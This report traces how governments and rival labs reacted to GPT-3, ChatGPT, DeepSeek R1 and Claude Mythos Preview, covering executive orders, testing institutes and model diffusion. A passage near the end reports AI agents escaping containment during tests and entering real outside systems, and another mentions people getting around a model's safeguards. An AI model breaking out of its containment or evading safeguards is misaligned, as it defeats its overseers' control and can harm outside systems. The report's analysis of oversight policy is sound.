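Even when a company's warning harms its own interests, it can look self-serving. *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei* (Stan, 2026) reports that in October 2026, as Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, Senator Bernie Moreno accused Amodei of an "alarmist approach" and called his comments "panic-inducing". Moreno sits on the committee that heard Altman play down the need for regulation the year before.

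The best argument for listening to lab leaders is that they see these capabilities first. No outsider could have told the Senate in July 2023 what Anthropic's unpublished biology study had found. Clark told Axios in 2024 that he was "made uneasy" by how much more Anthropic knew about the technology than lawmakers did. He said Anthropic passed on information partly to show how important it was for the government to understand AI for itself, a point he had also made in 2018.

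Testing models before release would give officials some of that knowledge first-hand. The June 2026 order asks companies to hand over models for up to 30 days before release, but they can refuse. Quartz reported that Sacks praised the order because labs could comply "without delaying new model releases".

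## How did governments respond to GPT-3, ChatGPT and DeepSeek?

Congress enacted little of what lab leaders asked for, but governments may react more strongly to AI systems than to the people who build them. The responses to three releases provide a rough test of this. GPT-3 was a large jump in capability in 2020, and most governments ignored it. ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, and within a year China had new rules on AI, Britain had held a summit and the US president had signed a long executive order. DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, also got US officials' attention, but they mostly worried about losing to China.

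### Two quiet years after GPT-3

Congress was already discussing AI more often when OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020. Its records for the 2019–20 session contain 506 mentions of AI, 3.4 times as many as in the previous session, according to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2022* (2022). Most of that session came before GPT-3. The next session had 295 mentions by its halfway point at the end of 2021, so interest was still growing, but far more slowly.

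Legislators' interest in AI then fell. Members of Congress proposed 134 AI-related bills in 2021 and 88 in 2022, and mentions of AI in 81 countries' legislatures dropped from 1,547 to 1,340, according to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023). If GPT-3 had alerted legislators, their interest should not have faded while developers were building on the model.

Congress passed some AI laws in this period, but they don't look like reactions to a language model. Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119* dates the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act to 1 January 2021, seven months after GPT-3, but House members had introduced a version in March 2020. A 2022 law required training for officials who buy technology for the government.

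European governments at first leaned towards leaving such models alone. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act based its rules on a system's purpose, which suited general-purpose models badly because they have no single purpose. That November, Slovenia, which was chairing negotiations among the member states, proposed exempting general-purpose AI unless somebody used it in a high-risk application (Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021)). France then took over the chair and in May 2022 proposed instead that developers of general-purpose systems meet "proportionate and tailored requirements and obligations" before putting the systems on the market (Open Future's *French compromise proposal* (2022)).

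GPT-3 may have influenced the French text, but there is little sign of it. Slovenia's examples of general-purpose AI included speech recognition and translation, which suggests negotiators had a broad class of tools in mind. Still, European governments were working on rules for general-purpose models six months before ChatGPT.

The American restriction on chip sales to China in October 2022 is the best candidate for a delayed response to GPT-3. ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview with a former White House adviser on AI, describes a small team that acted on scaling laws before most people had heard of them. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*, the interviewer, Mallaby, credits the officials involved with foresight, because people inside the labs believed in scaling laws but people outside often didn't. GPT-3 was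 the most striking public evidence for those laws at the time, so it probably contributed to the decision.

If so, it made the officials more competitive. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said that September that staying a couple of generations ahead of China was no longer enough, and that America needed "as large of a lead as possible". An official also gave a reason unrelated to language models, telling The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) that Chinese military exercises had "clarified" the need to act quickly.

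### What changed after ChatGPT

Mentions of AI in the legislatures of 80 countries rose from 1,247 in 2022 to 2,175 in 2023, and the number of AI bills in Congress doubled to 181, according to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024*. Congressional hearings on AI had 18 witnesses in 2022 and 131 in 2023, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. GPT-4 came out less than four months after ChatGPT, so annual figures can't separate their effects.

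The mentions are a crude measure because a speech promising to make a country an AI superpower counts as much as one warning of disaster, and because Stanford changes its list of countries from year to year. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) puts the 2023 total at only 1,557. But the jump in witnesses is too large for differences in counting to explain.

The increase in discussion of AI did not immediately lead to more laws. Across the countries that Stanford tracked, the number of AI-related laws passed fell from 39 in 2022 to 28 in 2023, only one of which was passed by the US Congress. Most of the important measures of 2023 came from presidents, ministers and regulators, who can act faster than legislatures, and some of those measures were started before ChatGPT was released.

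| Measure | Date | Under way before ChatGPT? | Later history |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's deep synthesis rules | 10 January 2023 | Yes | Generative AI measures followed in August |
| China's generative AI measures | 15 August 2023 | Probably not | Final text milder than the draft |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 30 October 2023 | Only parts of it | Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025 |
| Bletchley summit | 1–2 November 2023 | No sign of it | Further summits in Seoul and Paris |
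| EU duties for general-purpose models | Deal in December 2023 | Yes, in a weaker form | Applied from 2 August 2025 |

China's deep synthesis rules, which cover realistic AI-generated media such as deepfakes, took effect six weeks after ChatGPT's release, too soon to be a response. They require companies to verify users' identities, prevent illegal content and get consent before editing someone's biometric features, such as a face or voice. The August measures on generative AI look more like a reaction to chatbots. In a draft, regulators told developers to "ensure the truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity of the data" they trained on. In the final version, regulators tried not to hold the technology back. They asked only for effective measures to improve the data, focused on services with public implications, and encouraged companies to develop generative AI.

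ChatGPT's popularity surprised legislators in Brussels, according to *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024). The common position that member states adopted that winter would have let the Commission decide later what developers of general-purpose AI had to do. Open Future's *The Council adopts common position on the AI Act* notes that this part had not changed since September.

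ChatGPT made the subject more urgent but also divided the member states, The Next Web (2023) reported. By the final talks in December 2023, France, Germany and Italy wanted codes of conduct instead of binding rules for these models. France had drafted obligations for the models when it chaired the negotiations, though a chair's compromise text isn't necessarily what its own government wants. The European Parliament's tougher approach seems to have won, according to Agence Europe. The resulting duties began to apply two years and eight months after ChatGPT's release.

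Britain is the clearest example of a government responding to more capable AI models. Mentions of AI in Parliament rose from 146 in 2022 to 405 in 2023. The government set up a taskforce on frontier AI, arranged early access to companies' models, and invited other governments to Bletchley Park to discuss the risks. Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, endorsed a declaration on AI safety there. Britain also announced an AI Safety Institute, the first government-backed body for testing advanced models.

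The Biden administration began by getting seven companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, to promise on 21 July 2023 that they would test models internally and externally before launch and share information about risks. Executive Order 14110 followed in October. It gave more than 50 federal bodies over 100 tasks, according to Harris and Jaikaran (2024) in *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress*. The order required developers of models above a computing threshold to report to the government, including on their safety tests. It also covered labelling AI-generated content, privacy, civil rights, jobs and military use.

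Some of this continued older work. The order directed NIST to write guidelines for safe AI, adding to the risk framework that Congress had requested in 2021. The reporting duty for frontier models was new, and it seems much less likely to have been introduced without ChatGPT and GPT-4. It lasted less than 15 months because the next president cancelled the order, which took only a signature.

### DeepSeek in Trump's Washington

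R1 came out on 20 January 2025, the day Donald Trump returned to office and revoked Biden's order. Three days later Trump signed a new order directing officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to write an action plan for American dominance in AI (Federal Register (2025)). The administration had therefore chosen its direction before 27 January, when American technology shares fell on worries about DeepSeek.

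That day, Trump called R1 a "wake-up call for our industries" and said they should be "laser-focused on competing to win" (Meyer, 2025, *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek*). He also welcomed it as a sign that companies could build AI for less money. David Sacks, then the president's AI adviser, said R1 proved Trump right to revoke Biden's rules, because China had not hampered its companies with similar ones. Meyer pointed out that China had in fact recently adopted extensive safety rules for AI companies.

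R1 was some evidence for Scharre's warning, ten months earlier, that falling costs would spread dangerous abilities quickly. DeepSeek said it had trained the model for under $6 million. Although that figure left out earlier research and experiments, a newcomer had still come close to the leading American models very cheaply. But neither Trump nor Sacks presented R1 as a sign that dangerous abilities would spread. In February, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety", according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. The United States and Britain then declined to sign a declaration on inclusive and ethical AI that 60 countries supported.

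The White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025, with sections on innovation, infrastructure and diplomacy. That day, Trump also signed orders on data centres, AI exports and government purchasing. The plan fits what Trump said about DeepSeek, but also the instructions from 23 January, which came before he had said anything about DeepSeek. DeepSeek probably made the plan easier to defend without changing its aims much.

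People used R1 to argue for opposite policies on export controls. DeepSeek had said getting chips was its biggest bottleneck, which suggested the controls were working. Others thought the controls had simply forced Chinese engineers to become more efficient. Sam Bresnick of CSET told Meyer that the controls had reduced China's training capacity by only 10% to 15% so far, and might need another year or two to have their full effect.

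Robert Trager of Oxford University expected Trump to keep the most important controls. He thought Trump would probably also like a last-minute Biden rule that limited how many advanced chips most countries could buy, because it gave Washington bargaining power. The Trump administration scrapped that rule in May 2025. Although Sacks had called for vigilance about Chinese competition, he later argued for looser controls on chip sales to China.

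### Why did the reactions differ?

Capability alone doesn't explain how governments responded. ChatGPT originally ran on GPT-3.5, an improved version of GPT-3, which governments had largely ignored for two years. The bigger change was that anyone could now talk to the model, and a great many people did. This weakens the case that developers must build stronger models to alert governments, since OpenAI might have got much of the same attention earlier by adding a chat interface to a model it already had. GPT-4 then showed that the technology was still improving quickly, which may have made the risks of future models easier to believe.

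The government in office also matters, but comparing Biden's response to ChatGPT with Trump's response to DeepSeek exaggerates how much. DeepSeek's R1 was remarkable mainly because it was cheap and Chinese, so almost any American president would have seen it partly as competition. Biden's officials had also been thinking about competition when they restricted chip exports to China.

The varied responses to ChatGPT are better evidence, because governments were reacting to the same product. Chinese regulators were concerned with what it might output and who was using it. Britain concentrated on dangerous capabilities, and the EU extended a law it was already writing to cover the new models. In early 2024, India told companies to get government approval before launching new models, but entrepreneurs and investors objected, and it withdrew the requirement within a month. A developer can get officials'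 attention by releasing a model, but has little control over whether they see a danger, a business opportunity or a foreign rival.

### What lasted

The government institutes that test AI models still exist, though the political mood that led to their creation has passed. The United States and Britain each set one up in November 2023, and at a summit in Seoul the following May, Japan, Canada, France and several others promised their own. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to let the American institute examine their models before release.

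Trump's administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said at the time that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". But the administration kept the institute. Its staff compared a later DeepSeek model with other leading systems, and in 2026 the administration gave the institute the job of testing new models for security risks (*U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*).

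State legislatures kept passing AI laws after federal policy changed. Stanford counts fewer than ten AI-related state laws passed in 2020 and 150 in 2025. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy*, which uses a different method, counts 144 laws in 2025 out of 1,208 bills. Many of the laws concern topics such as deepfakes and companion chatbots, so the totals are a poor measure of how much states have prepared for more powerful models.

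California's SB 53 deals with those models directly. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have required safety tests before release and let the state's attorney general sue over harm. A report he commissioned then warned of "irreversible harms" and recommended transparency and protection for whistleblowers. SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto, requires large developers to disclose their safety procedures and report incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. New York passed its own transparency law, the RAISE Act, and Amodei writes that Anthropic supported both laws.

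In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal money from states with conflicting rules. But an executive order can't repeal a state law, and early in 2026 Illinois passed another transparency law, SB 315.

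## What did Claude Mythos Preview change in government in 2026?

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, the Trump administration had spent more than a year undoing federal AI rules and was fighting Anthropic in court. Eight weeks later, Trump signed an executive order on testing models like Mythos. The Biden administration, which was much keener on regulating AI, had issued its own order eleven months after ChatGPT's release. Mythos is therefore the best recent test of whether a new model can change the minds of officials who have dismissed warnings about AI.

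### What Anthropic announced

Mythos can find flaws in software and work out how to exploit them. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), it does this better than all but the most skilled people, and it had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had gone unnoticed for 27 years in an operating system known for its security.

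Anthropic decided not to release the model generally. It gave access to eleven organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software, so that they could fix flaws in their own software before attackers had similar tools. It offered them up to $100 million of free use. Anthropic also withheld the details of many flaws that nobody had fixed yet, publishing only cryptographic hashes that would let it prove later what it had found.

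Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, also tested the model, so officials didn't have to take all this on trust. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos completed 73% of expert-level hacking exercises. No model could complete any of these before April 2025. Mythos was also the first model to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The institute thinks the attack would take a person 20 hours. But nobody was defending the simulated network, so the institute couldn't tell whether the model could break into a well-protected one.

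Some people still thought Anthropic was exaggerating. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* recounts their argument that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did equally well on a range of cyber tests and that its launch caused no catastrophe. This argument is a fair reason to doubt the most alarming predictions, but the ability could still have been new in April, since a rival can match a real advance quickly.

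### Did Anthropic build Mythos to warn governments?

Anthropic does not seem to have built Claude Mythos Preview to alert policymakers. Its *System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and safety, describes a general-purpose model that was much better than its predecessors at reasoning, office work and helping with research. Anthropic's staff began using an early version widely on 24 February. Testing also revealed a "striking leap" in cyber skills, which led Anthropic to restrict access.

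Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* likewise attributes the danger to general improvements that every other leading lab is pursuing, not to special training in hacking. The blog post *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026) disputes this and suggests that Anthropic deliberately built up the model's cyber skills with reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Even if it did, that wouldn't show that Anthropic was trying to alert policymakers, because it could have had a commercial reason: companies pay for help with security.

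Anthropic set a price for partners to pay once the preview ended, and said it eventually wanted users to deploy "Mythos-class models at scale". But Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, said the company had never formally planned to make Mythos Preview generally available, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). So withholding it may have been less of a sacrifice than it looked.

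Anthropic wanted to raise an alarm once it had the model. Graham told Axios that "we need to talk publicly about this", though he was talking about the security industry. So the episode is good evidence of how officials respond to a dangerous model, but it doesn't show that anyone trained one in order to alert them.

### Briefings, bankers and the vice president

Anthropic told Platformer that it had briefed senior government officials before announcing Mythos, including at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models. Anthropic also offered to help the government evaluate Mythos, but Platformer couldn't establish whether anyone had accepted. Some information about the model was already public, because Anthropic had accidentally leaked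 a blog post about it two weeks before the announcement.

Financial regulators reacted fastest. On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called in the heads of large banks to make sure they knew about the risk and were taking precautions, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). The chief executives of Citigroup, Bank of America and Goldman Sachs were among those who attended. It helped that many of the executives were already in Washington. That Friday, the Bank of Canada met the country's major lenders to discuss Mythos, and the Bank of England was planning a similar meeting.

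Bank regulators had worried about cyberattacks for years and already made banks hold some capital in case of one. A model that was good at hacking made this familiar problem worse, and regulators had staff whose job was to deal with it. Mythos also added urgency for Bessent, who was already worried about AI, partly because of threats to the systems that banks use to move money, according to Semafor's *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries*.

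JD Vance is better evidence that a demonstration can change an official's mind. In his Paris speech, the vice president had dismissed worries about safety and suggested that AI companies asking for regulation might be trying to crush future competitors. In April 2026, after a White House briefing on the latest models, he held a call with the heads of the biggest AI companies. He was alarmed that attackers could use such models against small-town banks, hospitals and water plants, and that local governments couldn't cope, as Ramkumar, Schwartz and Andrews (2026) reported in *How Anthropic's Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos*. He told the executives, "We all need to work together on this."

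Reports conflict on when Vance became alarmed. heise online's *US government met with AI manufacturers before Mythos preview rollout*, citing CNBC, describes a call between Vance, Bessent and many of the same executives about a week before the announcement. TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs* puts Vance's call in the same week as a report that unauthorised users had gained access to Mythos, which would place it after the announcement. There may have been two calls. If the earlier date is right, officials took the model seriously before Anthropic had formally announced it, which would strengthen the case for briefing governments privately instead of releasing a model to frighten the public.

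Other people close to the White House were unmoved. David Sacks, still an adviser, said on his podcast that people were treating Mythos like "some existential threat". He didn't think it was one, as long as everyone used the new tools to improve their security. Some administration officials and congressional aides feared that the government was overreacting.

### Wanting the model and restricting it

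The government also wanted to use Mythos, even though the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported that by mid-April federal agencies were asking for access and the White House was discussing terms with the company. In May, Platformer reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) was using Mythos to look for flaws in Microsoft products. Some officials were trying to phase out Anthropic's models while others were trying to get more agencies access to them.

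At the end of April, the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give Mythos to about 70 more organisations, which would have brought the total to roughly 120, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Officials cited security and also worried that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve more companies as well as the government. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that computing power "is not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

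Each new organisation with access could repair its own software, but it also gave the model's abilities another way to leak, as the report of unauthorised users had just shown. The worry about computing power is harder to explain as a safety concern, and suggests that officials partly wanted to make sure the government got enough of a scarce and useful tool.

Officials and Anthropic also gave different accounts of the original decision to withhold Mythos. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, told Fox News that Anthropic had agreed to hold back the public release "until our officials have figured everything out". Anthropic said it made the decision because of its own test results. Hassett may have been describing an understanding reached after the briefings, but he made the government seem more in control than other reports suggest it was.

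### How the June order took shape

On 5 May, CAISI announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let it test their models before release (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). CAISI had had similar agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic since August 2024 (MeriTalk, *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*), so the practice predates Mythos, even though the new agreements look like a direct response to it. The White House was also discussing a plan for the Pentagon to lead safety tests of models used by federal, state and local governments. A source told Axios that this work had begun before Mythos (*Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models*). Mythos probably sped up these projects rather than starting all of them.

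The next day Hassett went much further, saying the White House was studying an order under which future models that might create vulnerabilities would be released only after they were proved safe, "just like an FDA drug", MeriTalk reported. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can keep a medicine off the market, so this sounded like a licensing system for AI. Allies of the administration objected, and the same day the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, posted that the administration would empower innovators, "not bureaucracy".

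Officials also disagreed about who was in charge. *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026) reports that Bessent thought Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was moving too slowly to protect banks and critical infrastructure. Trump was due to sign a milder order on 21 May at a ceremony with technology executives, but the White House called it off at the last minute. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, attributes the cancellation to doubts among Trump and his senior advisers and to opposition from technology executives.

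On 2 June, Trump signed an order nearly identical to a leaked draft. According to CSIS, the main difference was that the government had 30 days instead of 90 to examine a model early. Opponents of the order had won a shorter period, but examination was voluntary in both versions.

The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a three-step process. Officials develop a classified test of how good models are at hacking. The director of the NSA uses it to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The developer of such a model can then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing it with "other trusted partners", meaning companies like the ones that received Mythos. The government would then see the model before even a restricted release. The order also rules out using any part of this process to create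 a mandatory licence.

The order's instructions to agencies are firmer. The Treasury had 30 days to form a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes, in voluntary collaboration with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. CISA's director was to help get security tools to rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, much the same institutions Vance had worried about in April. Demonstrations are supposed to prompt this kind of preparation. CSIS doubted that it would go smoothly, because the order put the Treasury in charge of the clearinghouse and gave only consulting roles to the offices with most of the government's cyber expertise.

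### A release the government did stop

A week after Trump signed the order, Anthropic released two successors. Existing partners and about 150 more organisations in 15 countries got Mythos 5, while ordinary business customers got Fable 5, a version with extra safeguards. *When Models Are so Capable They Can't Be Released*, by the lawyer Forrest (2026), reports that on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic couldn't easily tell who was a foreign national, so it suspended both models for everyone.

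Ten days after signing an order that disclaimed any power to license AI models, the administration had in effect taken two of them off the market without needing a new law. Forrest mentions news reports that the government and a company using the models had found a way around some of the safeguards. If so, officials were reacting to a weakness in models that many people could already use, and they might not have gone so far after a private demonstration.

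The interruption was temporary, and by October Anthropic was offering a later model, Mythos 5.1, to security professionals who passed its checks. But the directive shows that a voluntary system can be less predictable for a company than a mandatory one with published rules. Anthropic had no standard it could meet in advance to be sure of keeping its models on sale.

### Did Mythos change the administration's approach?

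CSIS thinks worries about Mythos did "very little" to change it. The order opens by crediting American leadership in AI partly to a refusal to burden companies with regulation. Most major developers had already agreed to let CAISI test their models, so CSIS expected the new framework mainly to extend this testing to more agencies. In early May, before the cancelled ceremony, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* had described "a sea change" in Washington and Silicon Valley.

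Amodei thought Mythos had made the evidence undeniable, and he wanted binding rules. Along with his June essay, Anthropic published a legislative proposal modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration. An airliner has to pass technical tests before it carries passengers, and Amodei wanted the same for frontier models. He welcomed Trump's order as an incremental step, but worried that governments' early actions were at least a year behind the technology.

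| | June executive order | Anthropic's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those that reach a classified threshold for hacking ability | Those above a threshold of training compute |
| Risks tested | Cybersecurity | Cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three |
| Who tests | Federal agencies | A government agency, or private bodies that the government authorises and inspects |
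| Must developers take part? | No | Yes |
| Can officials block a release? | The order creates no such power | Yes, if a model poses unacceptable risks in the four areas |

Anthropic's proposal would also require developers to protect their models from theft and report serious incidents promptly. It limits the blocking power to the four risks and calls for safeguards against political favouritism. These limits matter because critics warned in Platformer that under any licensing system run by the Trump administration, officials might refuse to approve a model they considered "woke", or threaten refusal to get favours from its developer.

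The Mythos case supports only part of this proposal. Officials wrote an order about hacking after seeing a model that could do it. In April Anthropic judged that the risk of catastrophe from the model remained low, including from biological weapons and from the model acting against its developers' wishes. In June Amodei wrote that biological risks "may soon follow" and that serious risks from autonomous AI might not be far behind. He could well be right, but on those dangers he was still asking officials to act on a forecast.

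CSIS's verdict is too harsh on whether Mythos changed any minds, though it is right that the administration kept its general dislike of regulation. Vance went from mocking safety concerns to warning executives about them, and the administration, which had begun by revoking Biden's order, was now organising its own tests. CSIS itself calls the June order a tentative step in the right direction, driven mainly by policymakers' fears about new models.

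### Outside Washington

Britain needed fewer new arrangements because its AI Security Institute, set up after an earlier scare, had been tracking AI's hacking skills since 2023. The institute could test Mythos, publish the results and advise organisations as part of its normal work. Its advice was mostly ordinary good practice, such as installing security updates promptly and controlling who has access to a system. It also warned that other developers would probably produce models with the same abilities.

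Ahead of a summit in May, the United States and China were also considering official talks about the risks of AI, according to Ramkumar and colleagues. They don't report that Mythos was the reason. Anthropic had given both governments a motive to compete as well as to talk, by arguing in its announcement that the new cyber capabilities were another reason for America and its allies to keep a "decisive lead" in AI.

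### The September accord

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a broader agreement at the White House. The companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord was voluntary, though the White House was considering giving it legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. The same day, Trump told federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence", his preferred name for it.

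By then officials had another reason to act. LawAI noted in August that over the summer OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute had all disclosed serious failures to contain AI agents, some of which had entered real outside systems during tests. The accord's emphasis on companies' internal controls fits those incidents better than it fits Mythos, which mainly threatened other people's software. Mythos was a major cause of the June order but probably only partly responsible for the accord.

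Amodei wanted more than the accord offered. He had called for a slowdown that September, and in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he proposed placing evaluators inside labs and letting the government block risky training as well as dangerous releases. He also suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. These proposals address a gap in the June order, which applies only once a company is preparing to share a model. A developer can use a powerful model internally for months before then, and Anthropic's staff used Mythos for six weeks before the announcement. The power to block training would also let a government stop a future model like Mythos before anyone could demonstrate what it can do.

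The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met a task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Each company agreed that by 31 December it would form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor to do the same, according to Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*. Standards for internal controls and reviews by company boards are due in January, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Companies face no penalty for missing a deadline.

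## How did rival labs respond to landmark releases?

Rival labs follow the same announcements as governments do. About two weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos, while the White House was still working out how to respond, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public. Tests soon showed that it was nearly as good as Mythos at hacking. If a demonstration leads rivals to build stronger models sooner, policymakers lose some of the time it was meant to give them. But rivals may have been building those models anyway, as OpenAI was in this case.

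### What can a rival learn?

A rival lab can learn from a release that a result is possible, roughly what it costs, which method produces it, and whether customers want it. A developer that withholds a model still reveals some of this.

An announcement alone shows that a result is possible. This matters most when the next attempt is expensive, because executives can approve a large training run with less fear that the approach won't work. Developers also reveal information about cost if they publish a model's size or price. Anthropic withheld Mythos but set a price for its partners, which gave competitors a hint of what the model costs to run.

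Methods spread through papers and through people who changed labs. Students replicated GPT-2 while OpenAI was still withholding the full model. According to Hao, Geoffrey Irving moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in October 2019 and soon circulated a memo there on the benefits of larger language models, months before OpenAI announced GPT-3.

Demand is the hardest thing to judge from a withheld model, because nobody knows how many people will keep using a product or pay for it until the public can try it.

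### The scaling-laws paper and GPT-3

In January 2020, four months before GPT-3, Jared Kaplan, Dario Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI published a paper on scaling laws. They had trained language models of many sizes and measured each one's loss, a number that shows how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. Loss fell along a smooth curve as they added parameters, data or computation. For computation, used as efficiently as possible, the curve was roughly

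L ∝ C^(−0.05)

where L is the loss and C is the training compute. Ten times as much computation therefore multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, which is a reduction of 11%. The researchers also worked out how to divide a larger budget, and recommended spending most of it on a bigger model instead of more text.

A rival could now estimate how much a training run would reduce the loss before paying for it, although an 11% reduction sounds small. The paper couldn't show how useful a model with a lower loss would be, but GPT-3 did in May. It had 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier model of its type, and could learn many language tasks from a few examples. In June OpenAI opened access to outside developers, and excitement grew once people posted their own results online.

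In Hao's account, researchers at other companies wanted to follow OpenAI, but most of their executives didn't. Jeff Dean, then head of Google Research, urged his division to pool its computing power and train one giant model, but Google's leaders did not take up the idea until after ChatGPT's release. Researchers at Meta, then called Facebook, asked for similar resources. Their leaders weren't interested, so the researchers scraped together computing power themselves. Alibaba, Huawei and Baidu added large models to their research without dropping other projects. DeepMind was the exception and put more resources into language models after GPT-3.

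Cottier's *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a set of case studies published by Rethink Priorities, lists nine "GPT-3-like" models that other developers built before May 2022, including DeepMind's Gopher, Google's PaLM and Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 Titan. A model counts as "GPT-3-like" if it has the same general design as GPT-3 and used at least a comparable amount of training compute. In May 2022, Meta's researchers published OPT-175B, the first successful attempt to replicate GPT-3 itself. Its final training run cost an estimated $1.7 million, compared with $12 million for GPT-3, partly because chips had improved and partly because other developers had published useful software and advice.

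Most developers struggled to get enough computing power, but Google and DeepMind already had the chips, data and engineers. According to Rethink Priorities, they were held back by not realising how useful such models were or how predictably the models improved with scale. OpenAI's publications therefore gave the richest competitors the knowledge they mainly lacked.

It is uncertain how much this sped them up. Irving has said that colleagues at DeepMind had started scaling language models before GPT-3, but that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". Rethink Priorities estimates that if OpenAI had published neither paper, another developer would have discovered the scaling laws or built an equally capable model about six months later. Its 90% range is 1 to 18 months, so the estimate is little more than an informed guess.

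By the same estimates, OpenAI delayed the GPT-3 paper by four months and DeepMind delayed the Gopher paper by nine, both partly to put off wide access to a powerful model. The delays probably slowed the spread of similar models significantly, although Cottier did not try to calculate by how much. Unlike Anthropic with Mythos, the two companies kept quiet about their results as well as holding back the models.

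### ChatGPT and the executives

By the time OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google already had most of what it needed to build a competitor. Its researchers had invented the transformer, the design behind the GPT models. It had also built a chatbot, LaMDA, and in May 2022 had presented a version for the public to try. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said in a 2026 interview reported by PPC Land that an earlier internal version was "a lot more toxic" and that Google had set itself a higher bar for quality. ChatGPT's release mainly taught Google that huge numbers of people would use an imperfect chatbot.

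Within weeks of ChatGPT's release, Google executives were treating it as a "code red" threat to the search business, according to a New York Times story summarised in SiliconANGLE's *Report says Google is panicking over threat posed by OpenAI's chatbot* (2022). Fortune (2023) reported that Google CEO Sundar Pichai later said he wasn't the one who used the phrase, but didn't deny that someone had. On 6 February 2023 Google announced a test launch of Bard, a chatbot that ran on LaMDA.

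In April 2023 Google merged its two main AI research groups, Google Brain and DeepMind, to "accelerate our progress in AI" (Google DeepMind, 2023). *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023) called the merger the company's latest move to avoid falling behind. The combined lab released its first Gemini model that December.

Pichai has given two estimates of when Google would have launched a chatbot without ChatGPT. In 2025 he said "maybe a few months down the line" (Goldman, 2025, *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*). In the 2026 interview he guessed about nine months (The Mainstream, *Sundar Pichai says Google built chatbot tech before ChatGPT but delayed launch*). If he was counting from ChatGPT's release, OpenAI brought Google's launch forward by between a few weeks and seven months. Pichai has an interest in saying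 that Google was close behind, so the true figure could be higher.

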